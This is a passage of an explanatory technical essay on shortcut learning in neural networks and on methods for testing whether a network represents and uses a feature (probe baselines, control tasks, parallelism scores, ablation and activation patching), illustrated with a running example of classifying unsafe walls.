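The best possible classifier may use both the shortcut and the core feature if neither predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even if the core feature predicted the label better. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks without a non-linear function between layers had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

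For very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they also derived a formula in which the feature with the larger product *a* × μ has the greater influence, where *a* is the feature's scale and μ rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this formula, an 85% shortcut has more influence than a 90% core feature once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the derivation approximates the network's behaviour and assumes that examples with the same label lie close together, which is a poor assumption for features that are wrong 10% or 15% of the time. In the experiments on depth, the shortcut's scale was 64 times the core feature's.

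In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18 relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. They found the same bias with Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, the network classified more birds correctly in pictures where the bird and background didn't match.

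Something similar seems to hold for text. The 2026 forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes 1,326 contests between pairs of features that matched perfectly in training. In one, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose. A small language model trained on a yes-or-no label then classified Spanish prose and English code by their language, so language won. Because both features in a pair predicted the label equally well, the researchers could give each of 37 features a single strength score, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs they had not been fitted to, or 96.5% when the classifier was a probe on the frozen model.

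A feature's strength for a probe depended mainly on how far it moved the model's average activations. This measure predicted strength much less well when training changed the model's own weights. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, while properties of the whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest. An automated research system ran many of the experiments. The post gives its overall story about an 80% chance of being correct and says at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong.

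### Why a shortcut can keep its hold after training

Availability explains why a network learns a shortcut first, but it doesn't fully explain why the network still relies mainly on the shortcut after learning to classify the exceptions to it in the training data correctly.

One explanation is based on margins. Suppose a network outputs a positive number for "unsafe" and a negative one for "safe". The margin on an example is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, never reaches zero, so training continues to widen the margins after every answer is correct. Earlier research attributed shortcut learning to this widening and proposed penalizing large outputs, so that widening the margins further would no longer reduce the total loss.

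*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that the remedy can fail. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that gives, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. The kernel splits the network's output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that sets how fast training learns it. The error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is now the eigenvalue.

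They analyse a linear network on data that fall into groups. Most examples belong to large groups in which the shortcut holds, and a few belong to small groups in which it fails. The large groups produce the patterns with large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut quickly. After training with a squared-error loss, which aims for outputs of exactly +1 and −1, the weight on the pattern for one group is, apart from its sign,

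w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its average from the origin, and *v* is the average spread within groups. (This simple form requires the groups' averages to lie at right angles to one another.) Take two groups with 95% and 5% of the data, and let *m* = 1. If *v* = 0.05, the weights are 0.95 and 0.5, so the large group has almost twice the influence. If there is no spread, both weights are 1 and the sizes of the groups don't matter.

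Lim and colleagues then prove that as the penalty on large outputs grows, the balance between the patterns approaches the one that squared-error training gives. That balance favours the shortcut, so narrowing the margins doesn't remove the preference for it. In small experiments with a ReLU network, the boundary between the labels moved as they predicted.

This result seems to contradict the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, but the two studies differ in what they varied. Hermann and colleagues varied the scale of a feature and, in their theory, assumed almost no spread within groups. Lim and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups and found that size mattered because of the spread within them. Since a linear network can't compute an XOR, Lim and colleagues' theory describes how ready-made cues jointly determine the output, but not how a network builds a label rule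 from its parts. They also tested a practical network, ResNet-18, and found that shortcut labels aligned with the fast-learned patterns better than the true labels did. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so some agreement is unsurprising.

### When the causes win

Under other conditions, ordinary training drops the shortcut. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies data in which some features cause the label and others result from it. The chalk cross results from the label, because surveyors draw it after deciding a wall is unsafe. When the causal features were strongly correlated, the trained transformer relied almost exclusively on them. The researchers call this Correlation Crowding-Out.

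In the paper's explanation, the weights for the dominant causal direction first grow quickly while the others stay small, which the paper calls "occupation". The transformer's attention, which sets how much each part of the input counts, then shifts towards the causes and away from the consequences. This second step is the "crowding-out". The proof covers only a simplified transformer and the smallest possible causal chain, and it assumes a "dominant-coordinate condition". The same process was also observed in experiments with images and language.

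The two theories reach different conclusions, but in both, whatever training learns fastest keeps the largest influence. Lim and colleagues assume that the shortcut groups most of the data, while Zhang and colleagues assume strongly correlated causes with one dominant direction. Neither result establishes which assumption a given data set will satisfy. Crowding-out seems unlikely in the wall photographs, because cracks and load-bearing walls are independent of each other and each has a correlation of only 0.58 with the label, compared with 1 for a cross that surveyors never forget.

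Errors in the labels favour the shortcut even more. *CausalNTP* (2026) examines models that predict the next item in a sequence, and finds that when the target is noisy, they use its consequences to predict it because its causes alone can't fully do so. The same would apply if a careless surveyor got 5% of the verdicts wrong but chalked a cross on every wall they condemned. A network that computed A AND B perfectly would match 95% of the labels, while one that detected chalk would match all of them. The shortcut would then be the better predictor as well as the easier one to learn, and more photographs of the same kind would only strengthen it.

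### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A network's design affects which cues it can use. Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, cut the picture into patches and use attention to combine them. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a small white square in each training image, at a position that depended on the class, and then tested the networks with and without it. Without the square, accuracy dropped least for convolutional networks, more for fully connected networks, and most for vision transformers. High learning rates made these drops larger.

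A shortcut based on position may make convolutional networks look less prone to shortcuts than they are, for the same reason that they could not have used position to tell stars from moons. Position may also explain why transformers did worst, since they usually receive an explicit code for each patch's position. The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its results section reports the greatest reliance on the shortcut in transformers with position codes, but its abstract reports it in those without them.

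With more natural shortcuts, no network design consistently does best. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) took five networks already trained on general photographs and trained them further on two yes-or-no tasks. The first used Waterbirds, with 95% of birds on the matching background. The second was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, in a data set with coloured patches in nearly half of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones. For the tests, they pasted patches into malignant pictures too. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst combination of label and shortcut.

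| Network | Design | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | convolutional | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | transformer | 66% | 12% |

The transformers did worst on the skin lesions, but on Waterbirds they beat two of the three convolutional networks. The differences among the convolutional networks were as large as many of the differences between them and the transformers.

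Le and colleagues also varied the share of Waterbirds training pictures in which the background didn't match the bird. ResNet-18 classified 84% of waterbirds on land correctly when half the training pictures were mismatched, 46% when 5% were, and 22% when none were. A network that used only the background would score 0% on those birds, so ResNet-18 still relied partly on the birds themselves even when every training picture matched. Its earlier training on general photographs probably helped, because it would have given the network ways to tell birds apart before it saw this task.

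### Predicting the outcome for the walls

If the cross matches every label in the wall photographs, the availability of each feature allows a reasonable guess, before training, at what the network will learn. A large white cross is probably much easier to extract than a hairline crack, and whether a wall bears load may depend on its position in the whole building. Probing for A, B and S in an untrained network of the same design, or in the pretrained network if training will start from one, would roughly rank their availability.

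The label rule also matters. An equally visible cross would have a much bigger head start under XOR than under A AND B, because in the first training steps XOR provides almost no signal for learning the component features, while A AND B provides some.

If the cross sometimes disagrees with the label, the kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Suppose surveyors forget to mark some unsafe walls but never mark a safe one. A network that uses only the cross will make mistakes, so training will push it towards using cracks and load-bearing walls. But training won't penalise it for also using the cross, because the rule "(A AND B) OR S" fits every photograph. A network that learned this rule would recognise unsafe walls without a cross, but it would also label a safe wall unsafe if it had one.

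Suppose instead that surveyors mark every unsafe wall, and children chalk crosses on some walls without cracks. The cross alone no longer gives the right label for every wall, but "A AND S" (cracked and marked) does. The network will probably learn about cracks but nothing useful about load-bearing walls. To rule out every alternative to A AND B, the training data would need all four kinds of conflict input, with enough examples of each. In the language-model contests in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the number of such counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. In 69% of pairs, adding one of the two missing combinations of features to the training data was enough to correct the model's answers on the other, though this usually failed when the shortcut was the much stronger feature.

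These predictions are least reliable when the cues are closely matched. In those cases, about 40% of the fine-tuned language models gave the same answer to almost every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

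## How do you probe for component features, and what must the score be compared with?

Suppose the surveyors stop chalking crosses, and the engineer trains a network on equal numbers of all four kinds of wall. The network gets the verdicts right. An investigator then trains a probe to find out whether one of the network's layers holds the simpler fact "cracked". The probe is easy to train, but its score is harder to interpret, because a probe can reach, say, 80% even if training on the verdicts taught the network nothing about cracks.

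### Training a probe for cracks

The investigator needs new photographs labelled for cracks, and the network must never have received those labels. With the network frozen, they train a linear probe on one layer's activations for some of the photographs, measure its accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for every layer. All photographs of one building should be on the same side of the split, or the probe may recognise the building instead of the crack.

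Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, followed this procedure to look for concepts such as ambition and envy in language models. They generated pairs of texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without, so that the probes could not rely on style. The equivalent for walls would be to photograph each wall before and after a builder repairs the crack. They trained five probes with different seeds on each layer, using 70% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. Accuracy was close to 50% at the input layer, where the probe received only the last piece of the text, and well above 50% in all later layers.

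Researchers usually choose a linear probe because it imitates a later layer, which also starts by computing weighted sums. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the imitation is imperfect, since most layers then apply a non-linear function. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is absent, because the layer may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

### What the label gives away

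Imagine an inspector who has never seen the walls but has the list of correct verdicts. Every unsafe wall is cracked, so the inspector answers "cracked" for those and is always right. Most safe walls have no cracks, so the inspector answers "not cracked" for all of them. That is right for every uncracked wall, and uncracked walls make up half the total. If the label is the AND of *k* independent features, each true of half the walls, a share 2^(−k) of the walls is unsafe, and the inspector's accuracy is

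1/2 + 2^(−k)

The label-only baseline is the best accuracy you can get by guessing a feature from the label alone. It is 75% for two features, 62.5% for three and about 56% for four. For an XOR of two features it is 50%, because half the walls with each verdict are cracked.

A network that gives the right verdicts must encode the label in its last hidden layer, so a probe for cracks can score 75% there even if the layer encodes nothing else. This baseline changes with the mix of walls. If only 10% of walls are cracked and half bear load, guessing from the label alone scores 95%, and always answering "not cracked" scores 90%. A probe that scores 94% would then do worse than guessing from the label.

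An investigator can also measure the baseline by shuffling the crack labels among walls with the same verdict. The shuffle keeps the link between cracks and verdicts and breaks every other link, so a probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels should score about 75% if the layer holds the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar control for probes that separate a language model's successful hidden states from its failed ones. The success rate depended on a state's position, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control therefore shuffled the success and failure labels among states at the same position.

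Each probe was measured by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

### Probing among walls with the same label

The investigator probes only walls with the same label, so that the label can't help the probe. With AND, every unsafe wall is cracked, so the probe has to be run on the safe walls. These are cracked partitions, sound load-bearing walls and sound partitions. Answering "not cracked" for all of them is right two thirds of the time, so the baseline is 67%.

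A and B are independent among all the walls, but restricting the test to safe walls makes them correlated. A safe wall that bears load can't be cracked, so the correlation is −1/2. A layer that holds only B therefore gives some information about A. The investigator can deal with this by training two more probes, one to tell cracked partitions from sound partitions, and the other to tell cracked partitions from sound load-bearing walls. Chance is 50% for both probes if each pair has equal numbers of the two kinds of wall.

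The table gives the best accuracy that a linear probe could reach if the layer held one thing and nothing else.

| What the layer holds | All safe walls | Cracked partition or sound partition | Cracked partition or sound load-bearing wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| B only | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| The sum A + B | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row matters most because a network can get every AND label right from the sum alone. The sum passes the first pair test perfectly, since a cracked partition has more evidence against it than a sound one, but it fails the second, since both walls there meet exactly one condition. The lower of the two pair scores is a useful single number because only a layer that separates cracked partitions from both other kinds can score well on it.

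This method doesn't work with XOR because, among walls with the same label, A determines B, so a probe can't distinguish a layer that holds A from one that holds B. The investigator should probe all four kinds of wall together, where neither the label nor B by itself gives any information about A.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a related method that keeps all the walls. The investigator trains one probe on the label and the activations together and another on the label alone, then subtracts the second score from the first:

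gain = Perf([y; h]) − Perf([y; 0])

Here *y* is the label, *h* is the activations, and the zero stands in for the missing activations. This can reveal information that comparing a score with the baseline would miss. Suppose an early layer gives a blurry reading of cracks that is right for 75% of each kind of wall. Its score equals the label-only baseline, so it seems to add nothing. But a probe with both the label and the blurry reading can reach 81%, because it gets all the unsafe walls and three quarters of the safe ones right.

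Hewitt and colleagues measured the gain in bits instead of accuracy. For two-feature AND, the label supplies 0.31 of the one bit needed to determine whether a wall is cracked, which leaves at most 0.69 for the activations to add. They applied the method to the language model ELMo, with the word itself as the baseline in place of the wall example's label. Simple subtraction had suggested that the second layer held noticeably less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 against 0.20 bits), but the difference was smaller with conditional probing (0.20 against 0.22). Most of the information the second layer had lost was available from the word alone.

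A probe for a feature can also pick up the label, even when it doesn't need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a layer in which one set of numbers encodes a feature perfectly and another set encodes the label. They proved that a linear probe for the feature will still put some weight on the label's numbers if those numbers give the right answer for the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because using both sets widens the margin. This doesn't affect the probe's accuracy, but its direction becomes a mixture of feature and label, which matters to anyone who later uses that direction to alter the feature inside the network. Training the probe only on walls with the same verdict avoids this.

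### Pixels, untrained networks and random labels

Even when a probe beats the label, training may not have created what the probe found. One way to check is to train the same linear probe on the raw pixels. As Ivanova and colleagues explain, if each layer computes only from the one before it, no layer can contain information about cracks that the photograph lacks. But a layer can make that information easier to extract. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decrypting a document, which makes the text readable without adding information about its topic. If the pixel probe does as well as the layer probe, the network has not made information about cracks easier to extract by that layer.

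The next comparison is with the probe's score on an untrained network of the same design, or on the pretrained network if training started from one, because a probe may already detect cracks well in that network.

Random control labels test whether the probe is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

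| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Layers could also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

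To do the same for walls, the investigator could assign each building one random answer for all its photographs, then split those photographs between the training and test sets. A high control score would mean that the probe can memorise buildings. If every photograph showed a different building, even a powerful probe could not predict the random answers for new photographs, and the control score would be near chance.

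*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a low score may only mean that individual words are hard to recognise from that layer's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them instead. A probe that memorises takes many bits to describe, so it scores badly even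 if it is accurate.

Random labels also can't reveal a difference in how the photographs were collected. If the cracked walls come mostly from one camera, the probe may detect the camera. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions, therefore adds a second control. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For walls, this classifier might use brightness, resolution and camera type, and the probe should score clearly higher.

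### A network that has no need of the feature

A feature may have nothing to do with the label rule even if training made it easier to read. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested for this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that differences in tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups of networks for tense, using a mix of past- and present-tense sentences.

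In one design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network that never needed tense and 82.9% on the ordinary one, where chance was 50%. Someone who probed only the ordinary network could have concluded that judging these sentences teaches a network about tense. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers representing words that another program had learned from a large body of text. When training started with random embeddings instead, the score for the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

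For walls, the engineer could relabel the same photographs by a rule that ignores cracks, such as "load-bearing", and train a second network on those labels. The photographs still show both cracked and sound walls, but predicting the new labels doesn't require distinguishing them. If a probe detects cracks as accurately from the second network as from the original, the role of cracks in the verdict does not explain why the original network represents them.

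### The feature-trained network

All these comparisons set a level that the score should exceed, but they don't show how high it could have gone. A score of 81% would be disappointing if the same design could reach 99%, but excellent if the photographs were so blurry that 82% was the limit. To find out, the engineer trains a second network, the feature-trained network, with the same design, photographs and amount of training, but with two outputs, "cracked" and "load-bearing", in place of the verdict. The investigator then trains new probes on it, because the two networks may encode the same feature in different directions. The investigator should compare each network's best layer as well as matching layers, since a feature may be easiest to read at different depths in the two networks.

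Suppose the lower of the two pair scores comes out as follows (the figures are invented).

| What the probe reads | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 54% |
| Untrained network | 61% |
| Network trained on "load-bearing" | 66% |
| Network trained on the verdict | 81% |
| Feature-trained network | 94% |

The gap between the label-trained and feature-trained networks is 13 points. A report should give that gap and all five scores, with the spread over several trained networks of each kind. It can also give the share of the possible improvement that training on the verdict achieved:

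share = (L − C) / (F − C)

L is the score for the label-trained network, F is the score for the feature-trained one, and C is the highest control score. Here the share is 15/28, or 54%. Measured from chance instead of C, it would be 31/44, or 70%, but that would include information a network would have held without the verdicts. If F and C are close, a small error in any score changes the share greatly, so the gap in points is the safer figure.

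When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged ten image classes into five labels, the gap was close to zero, but it may not be for other labels and networks. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) similarly compared two versions of a language model whose predictions pass through a limited set of numbers, which they call concept dimensions. They trained both versions to predict the right label, but also penalized one for spreading information over many dimensions or repeating it.

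On a news-topic task with four labels, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 94.1% and 94.4%, but their dimensions differed greatly. The average correlation between dimensions was 0.45 in the label-only version and 0.20 in the other. Removing the most influential dimensions lowered the predicted topic's probability more than removing random ones did, but the difference was only 0.05 in the label-only version, compared with 0.40 in the other. Ranjbar and colleagues conclude that one should not assume the task loss alone will produce concept structure.

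But their evidence is mixed. On a second task, labelling emotions, the label-only dimensions were again more redundant, but removing the influential ones had a larger effect than in the other version (0.37 against 0.28). Neither version was trained on named features, and the researchers did not test whether the dimensions matched the parts of a known label rule. The study shows that two networks with almost the same accuracy can organise information very differently, so you can't infer from accurate verdicts that a label-trained network resembles a feature-trained one.

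### Does "cracked" look the same in every kind of wall?

A probe can find a feature even if the layer encodes it differently for each kind of wall. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of the four kinds, as some ReLU networks nearly do. A probe can detect cracks perfectly by adding the unit for cracked partitions to the unit for cracked load-bearing walls, although no single unit represents cracks in general.

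Alleman and colleagues use two measures that detect this, both from a 2020 neuroscience study by Bernardi and colleagues. The first is the parallelism score. Let *m*₁₀ be the average activations for walls that are cracked but not load-bearing, and name the other three averages in the same way. The score for A is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

PS = cos(m₁₁ − m₀₁, m₁₀ − m₀₀)

Each arrow shows how the activations change when a wall goes from sound to cracked, the first for load-bearing walls and the second for partitions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With *k* features, the other features have 2^(k−1) settings, each with its own arrow. The score is then the average cosine over all pairs of arrows.

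The second measure is cross-condition generalisation. The investigator trains the probe for A only on walls where B is false, then tests it only on walls where B is true. All the training walls are safe, so the probe can't learn to use the label. With more than two features, the investigator trains on one setting of the features not being probed, tests on all the other settings, and averages the results over every choice of training setting.

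The two measures can disagree, as the scores for four idealised layers show.

| What the layer holds | Ordinary probe for A | Parallelism score | Cross-condition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 75% | undefined | 50% |
| The sum A + B | 75% | 1 | 50% |
| One unit for each kind of wall | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| A and B in perpendicular directions | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The sum gets a perfect parallelism score because a crack always raises it by the same amount. It fails the cross-condition test because the threshold the probe learns on partitions is wrong for load-bearing walls. Among partitions, a total of one condition means "cracked", but every load-bearing wall already meets one condition, so the probe classifies them all as cracked. In larger tasks, Alleman and colleagues likewise found networks that differed greatly in parallelism but little in cross-condition accuracy, particularly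 networks with few outputs.

For an AND label, the result can also depend on the direction of the cross-condition test. If the investigator trains the probe on load-bearing walls instead, "cracked" and "unsafe" coincide in the training data, and the probe may learn the label. On partitions, which are all safe, it would then classify every wall as uncracked and score 50%, even if the layer also held A in a weaker form. The standard average over both directions would hide this, so it is better to report the two results separately.

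### When the features themselves go together

So far, cracks and load-bearing walls have been independent. Suppose instead that load-bearing walls crack more often, so that A and B agree for 80% of walls, while each still holds for half. The share of unsafe walls rises to 40%, and the label-only baseline for cracks rises from 75% to 90%. A probe for cracks would score 80% on a layer that held only B. The remedy is to train and test the probes on equal numbers of walls with each of the four combinations of A and B, even if the network itself trained on the correlated mix.

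The feature-trained network can also fail to learn a feature that is correlated with another. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained networks to name the shapes in computer-generated pictures. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with many flat faces) always appeared together or not at all. On test pictures where the shapes were independent, the network recognised the torus 99.5% of the time but scored only 43% on the icosphere. It had learned to recognise the torus and used it to predict the icosphere. When a cube and a cone always went together, accuracy fell to 45% for the cube and to 81% for the cylinder, even though the cylinder had no unusual correlation with the cube or the cone.

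An ordinary test set, with the same correlations as the training data, did not reveal the problem. Heidemann and colleagues propose comparing accuracy on pictures where both features are present or both are absent with accuracy on pictures where only one is present. Another check is to remove the feature from a picture. In one example from a set of bird photographs, a network remained confident about the shape of the bill after the researchers had erased the bill.

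Training a separate network for each shape mostly prevented the damage to other shapes, raising the cylinder's accuracy by 18 points in the cube-and-cone case. Giving more weight to pictures with only one of the two correlated shapes helped with those two shapes, raising accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81% at a correlation of 0.94. If the feature-trained wall network had a weakness like this, its low score would make the label-trained network look better than it was.

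A different problem affects networks whose design includes named features. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts, such as "cracked" and "load-bearing", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The first stage usually passes on probabilities, such as 0.62 or 0.97, which can carry information other than the concepts. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it can obscure which concepts led to a prediction, which the design is meant to show.

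Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained the first part to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a data set that contained no 4s or 5s. The second part then had to tell odd digits from even ones using those two outputs. The correct answer to both concepts was "no" for every picture, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The outputs varied with each picture's distance from the boundary for "4" or "5", and that distance gave clues to which digit it was.

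Another of their experiments is closer to the wall example. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent features were true, but the network had named outputs for only two of them. Someone who knew the true values of those two could predict the label with an AUC of 0.875. The network reached 0.999 because joint training on the concepts and the label had put information about the third feature into the outputs for the other two. Each of those outputs predicted the missing feature with an AUC of about 0.75. Even when the network had named outputs for all three features, each output carried some information about the other two features.

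Mahinpei and colleagues tried several remedies, including a spare output for the missing feature and training that removed correlations between concepts, but information still leaked. Rounding each output to "yes" or "no" did not fully prevent leakage either, since a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a good deal about the digits. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) compare ten designs and credit only four with measures against leakage.

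An output's name is therefore poor evidence of what it contains, even in the wall network trained on features. If a second network can predict the verdict better from the "cracked" output than from the true crack labels, that output carries information about more than cracks. A direct check is to predict "load-bearing" from the "cracked" output on equal numbers of all four kinds of wall. If the output carried only information about cracks, the predictions would be no better than chance.

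## How do you tell whether the network uses a feature that a probe can read?

If the probe for cracks beats every baseline, and even separates cracked partitions from sound load-bearing walls, the layer holds A in a form that later layers could use. To find out whether they do, the investigator has to change the activations and check whether the verdict changes as it should under the rule A AND B.

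A feature can be easy to read and still have no route to the output. The next layer starts from weighted sums of the activations *h*, which we can write as *Wh*. Let *v* be a direction for which *Wv* = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh

and moving the activations along *v* makes no difference to the next layer. Such directions form the null space of *W*, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, analyse in detail. If cracked and sound walls differ only along *v*, a probe can score 100% on cracks although the next layer can't respond to them.

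A layer may also record cracks twice, once along *v* and once along a direction that later layers use. Probes that read either direction, or a mixture, will then be equally accurate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy which direction the model uses, if any.

### Three grades of evidence

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three grades of evidence that a model represents a feature.

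- **Weak decodability:** a probe reads the feature correctly from new inputs of the same kind as its training data. This doesn't rule out a correlate. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that really detects how common a word is.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, still reads the feature correctly after researchers change the part of the input that determines it. A probe for cracks should switch to "sound" when a builder repairs the crack and leaves the rest of the wall alone.
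- **Steerability:** changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as if the feature had changed.

For the steering test, they shift the activations just far enough for the probe to read the new value:

h′ = h + (new value − old value) w / ‖w‖²

where *w* is the probe's list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares.

They applied the three tests to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The feature was task progress, measured as the share of time remaining. A probe on the first layer of the language part accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. But its estimate hardly changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, so the probe was probably relying on the images alone. A new probe at layer 10, trained partly on changed instructions, gave estimates that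 did change with the instruction, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation in progress on ordinary instructions.

The researchers tried to steer the model by using the first-layer probe to shift that layer's activations forward by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not become like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but the first-layer probe had already failed the instruction test, so steering along other directions in the model might still work.

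### Ablating the direction for cracks

Suppose a layer holds A and B as separate numbers, *a* and *b*, each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and later layers output "unsafe" when *a* + *b* is above some threshold. The sum is 2 for unsafe walls and 0 or −2 for safe ones, so any threshold between 0 and 2 classifies every wall correctly.

Ablation removes or replaces *a* to see what changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version by Elazar and colleagues, often called amnesic probing. This method finds a feature's direction with a linear probe, removes that direction and measures the change in performance.

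The effect of an ablation depends on what replaces *a*. If the investigator sets *a* to zero, the total is just *b*. A network with a threshold of 0.5 then condemns every load-bearing wall, while one with a threshold of 1.5 passes every wall. Both networks use A in the same way, but the ablation changes their verdicts in opposite directions. Replacing *a* with its average has the same problem, because the average is also zero.

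In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recommend resampling instead, which means replacing *a* with its value for another wall chosen at random. The layer then receives a value that occurs normally but carries no information about the wall in the photograph.

If the network uses A, resampling should change half the verdicts on load-bearing walls and none on partitions, because a partition is safe with or without a crack. A quarter of all verdicts should change, and accuracy should fall from 100% to 75%. If the network holds A without using it, no verdicts should change. If the layer holds only the total A + B, the "direction for A" is the direction of the total, so resampling gives each wall the verdict of a random wall. Accuracy then falls to 62.5%, and the network calls a quarter of the partitions unsafe.

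This makes it essential to report load-bearing walls and partitions separately. Changing A should alter the verdict only when B is true, so a test on partitions alone would find no effect even in a network that uses cracks perfectly. And if the intervention does change the verdict on partitions, it has altered something besides A. (Under XOR, every change to A should change the verdict.)

### Swapping activations between walls

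Resampling draws its replacements at random, but the investigator can also choose specific ones. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the network processes a base wall and a source wall. The investigator copies part of the source's activations into the base run and lets the network finish.

Using a source wall that differs from the base only in A is a good test of whether the network uses cracks at all. But it can't show whether a layer holds A, the total, or the finished verdict, because copying any of these from a cracked load-bearing wall into a sound load-bearing one gives "unsafe". To tell them apart, the investigator needs a source that also differs from the base in B. The table gives the predicted verdict when the investigator copies only the supposed direction for A.

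| Base wall | Source wall | A held and used | A held but unused | Only A + B held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, load-bearing | Cracked, load-bearing | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Sound, load-bearing | Cracked partition | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Sound partition | Cracked partition | safe | safe | safe |
| Sound partition | Cracked, load-bearing | safe | safe | unsafe |

The second row is the most informative. Neither the base nor the source is unsafe, so the network can output "unsafe" only by combining the source's crack with the base's load.

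Researchers often summarise such tests by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the rule's prediction. For AND, an accuracy of 75% is no evidence that the network uses A. If the investigator draws base and source walls at random, a swap that does nothing still gives the predicted verdict 75% of the time, and so does a swap of the total.

### Causal scrubbing

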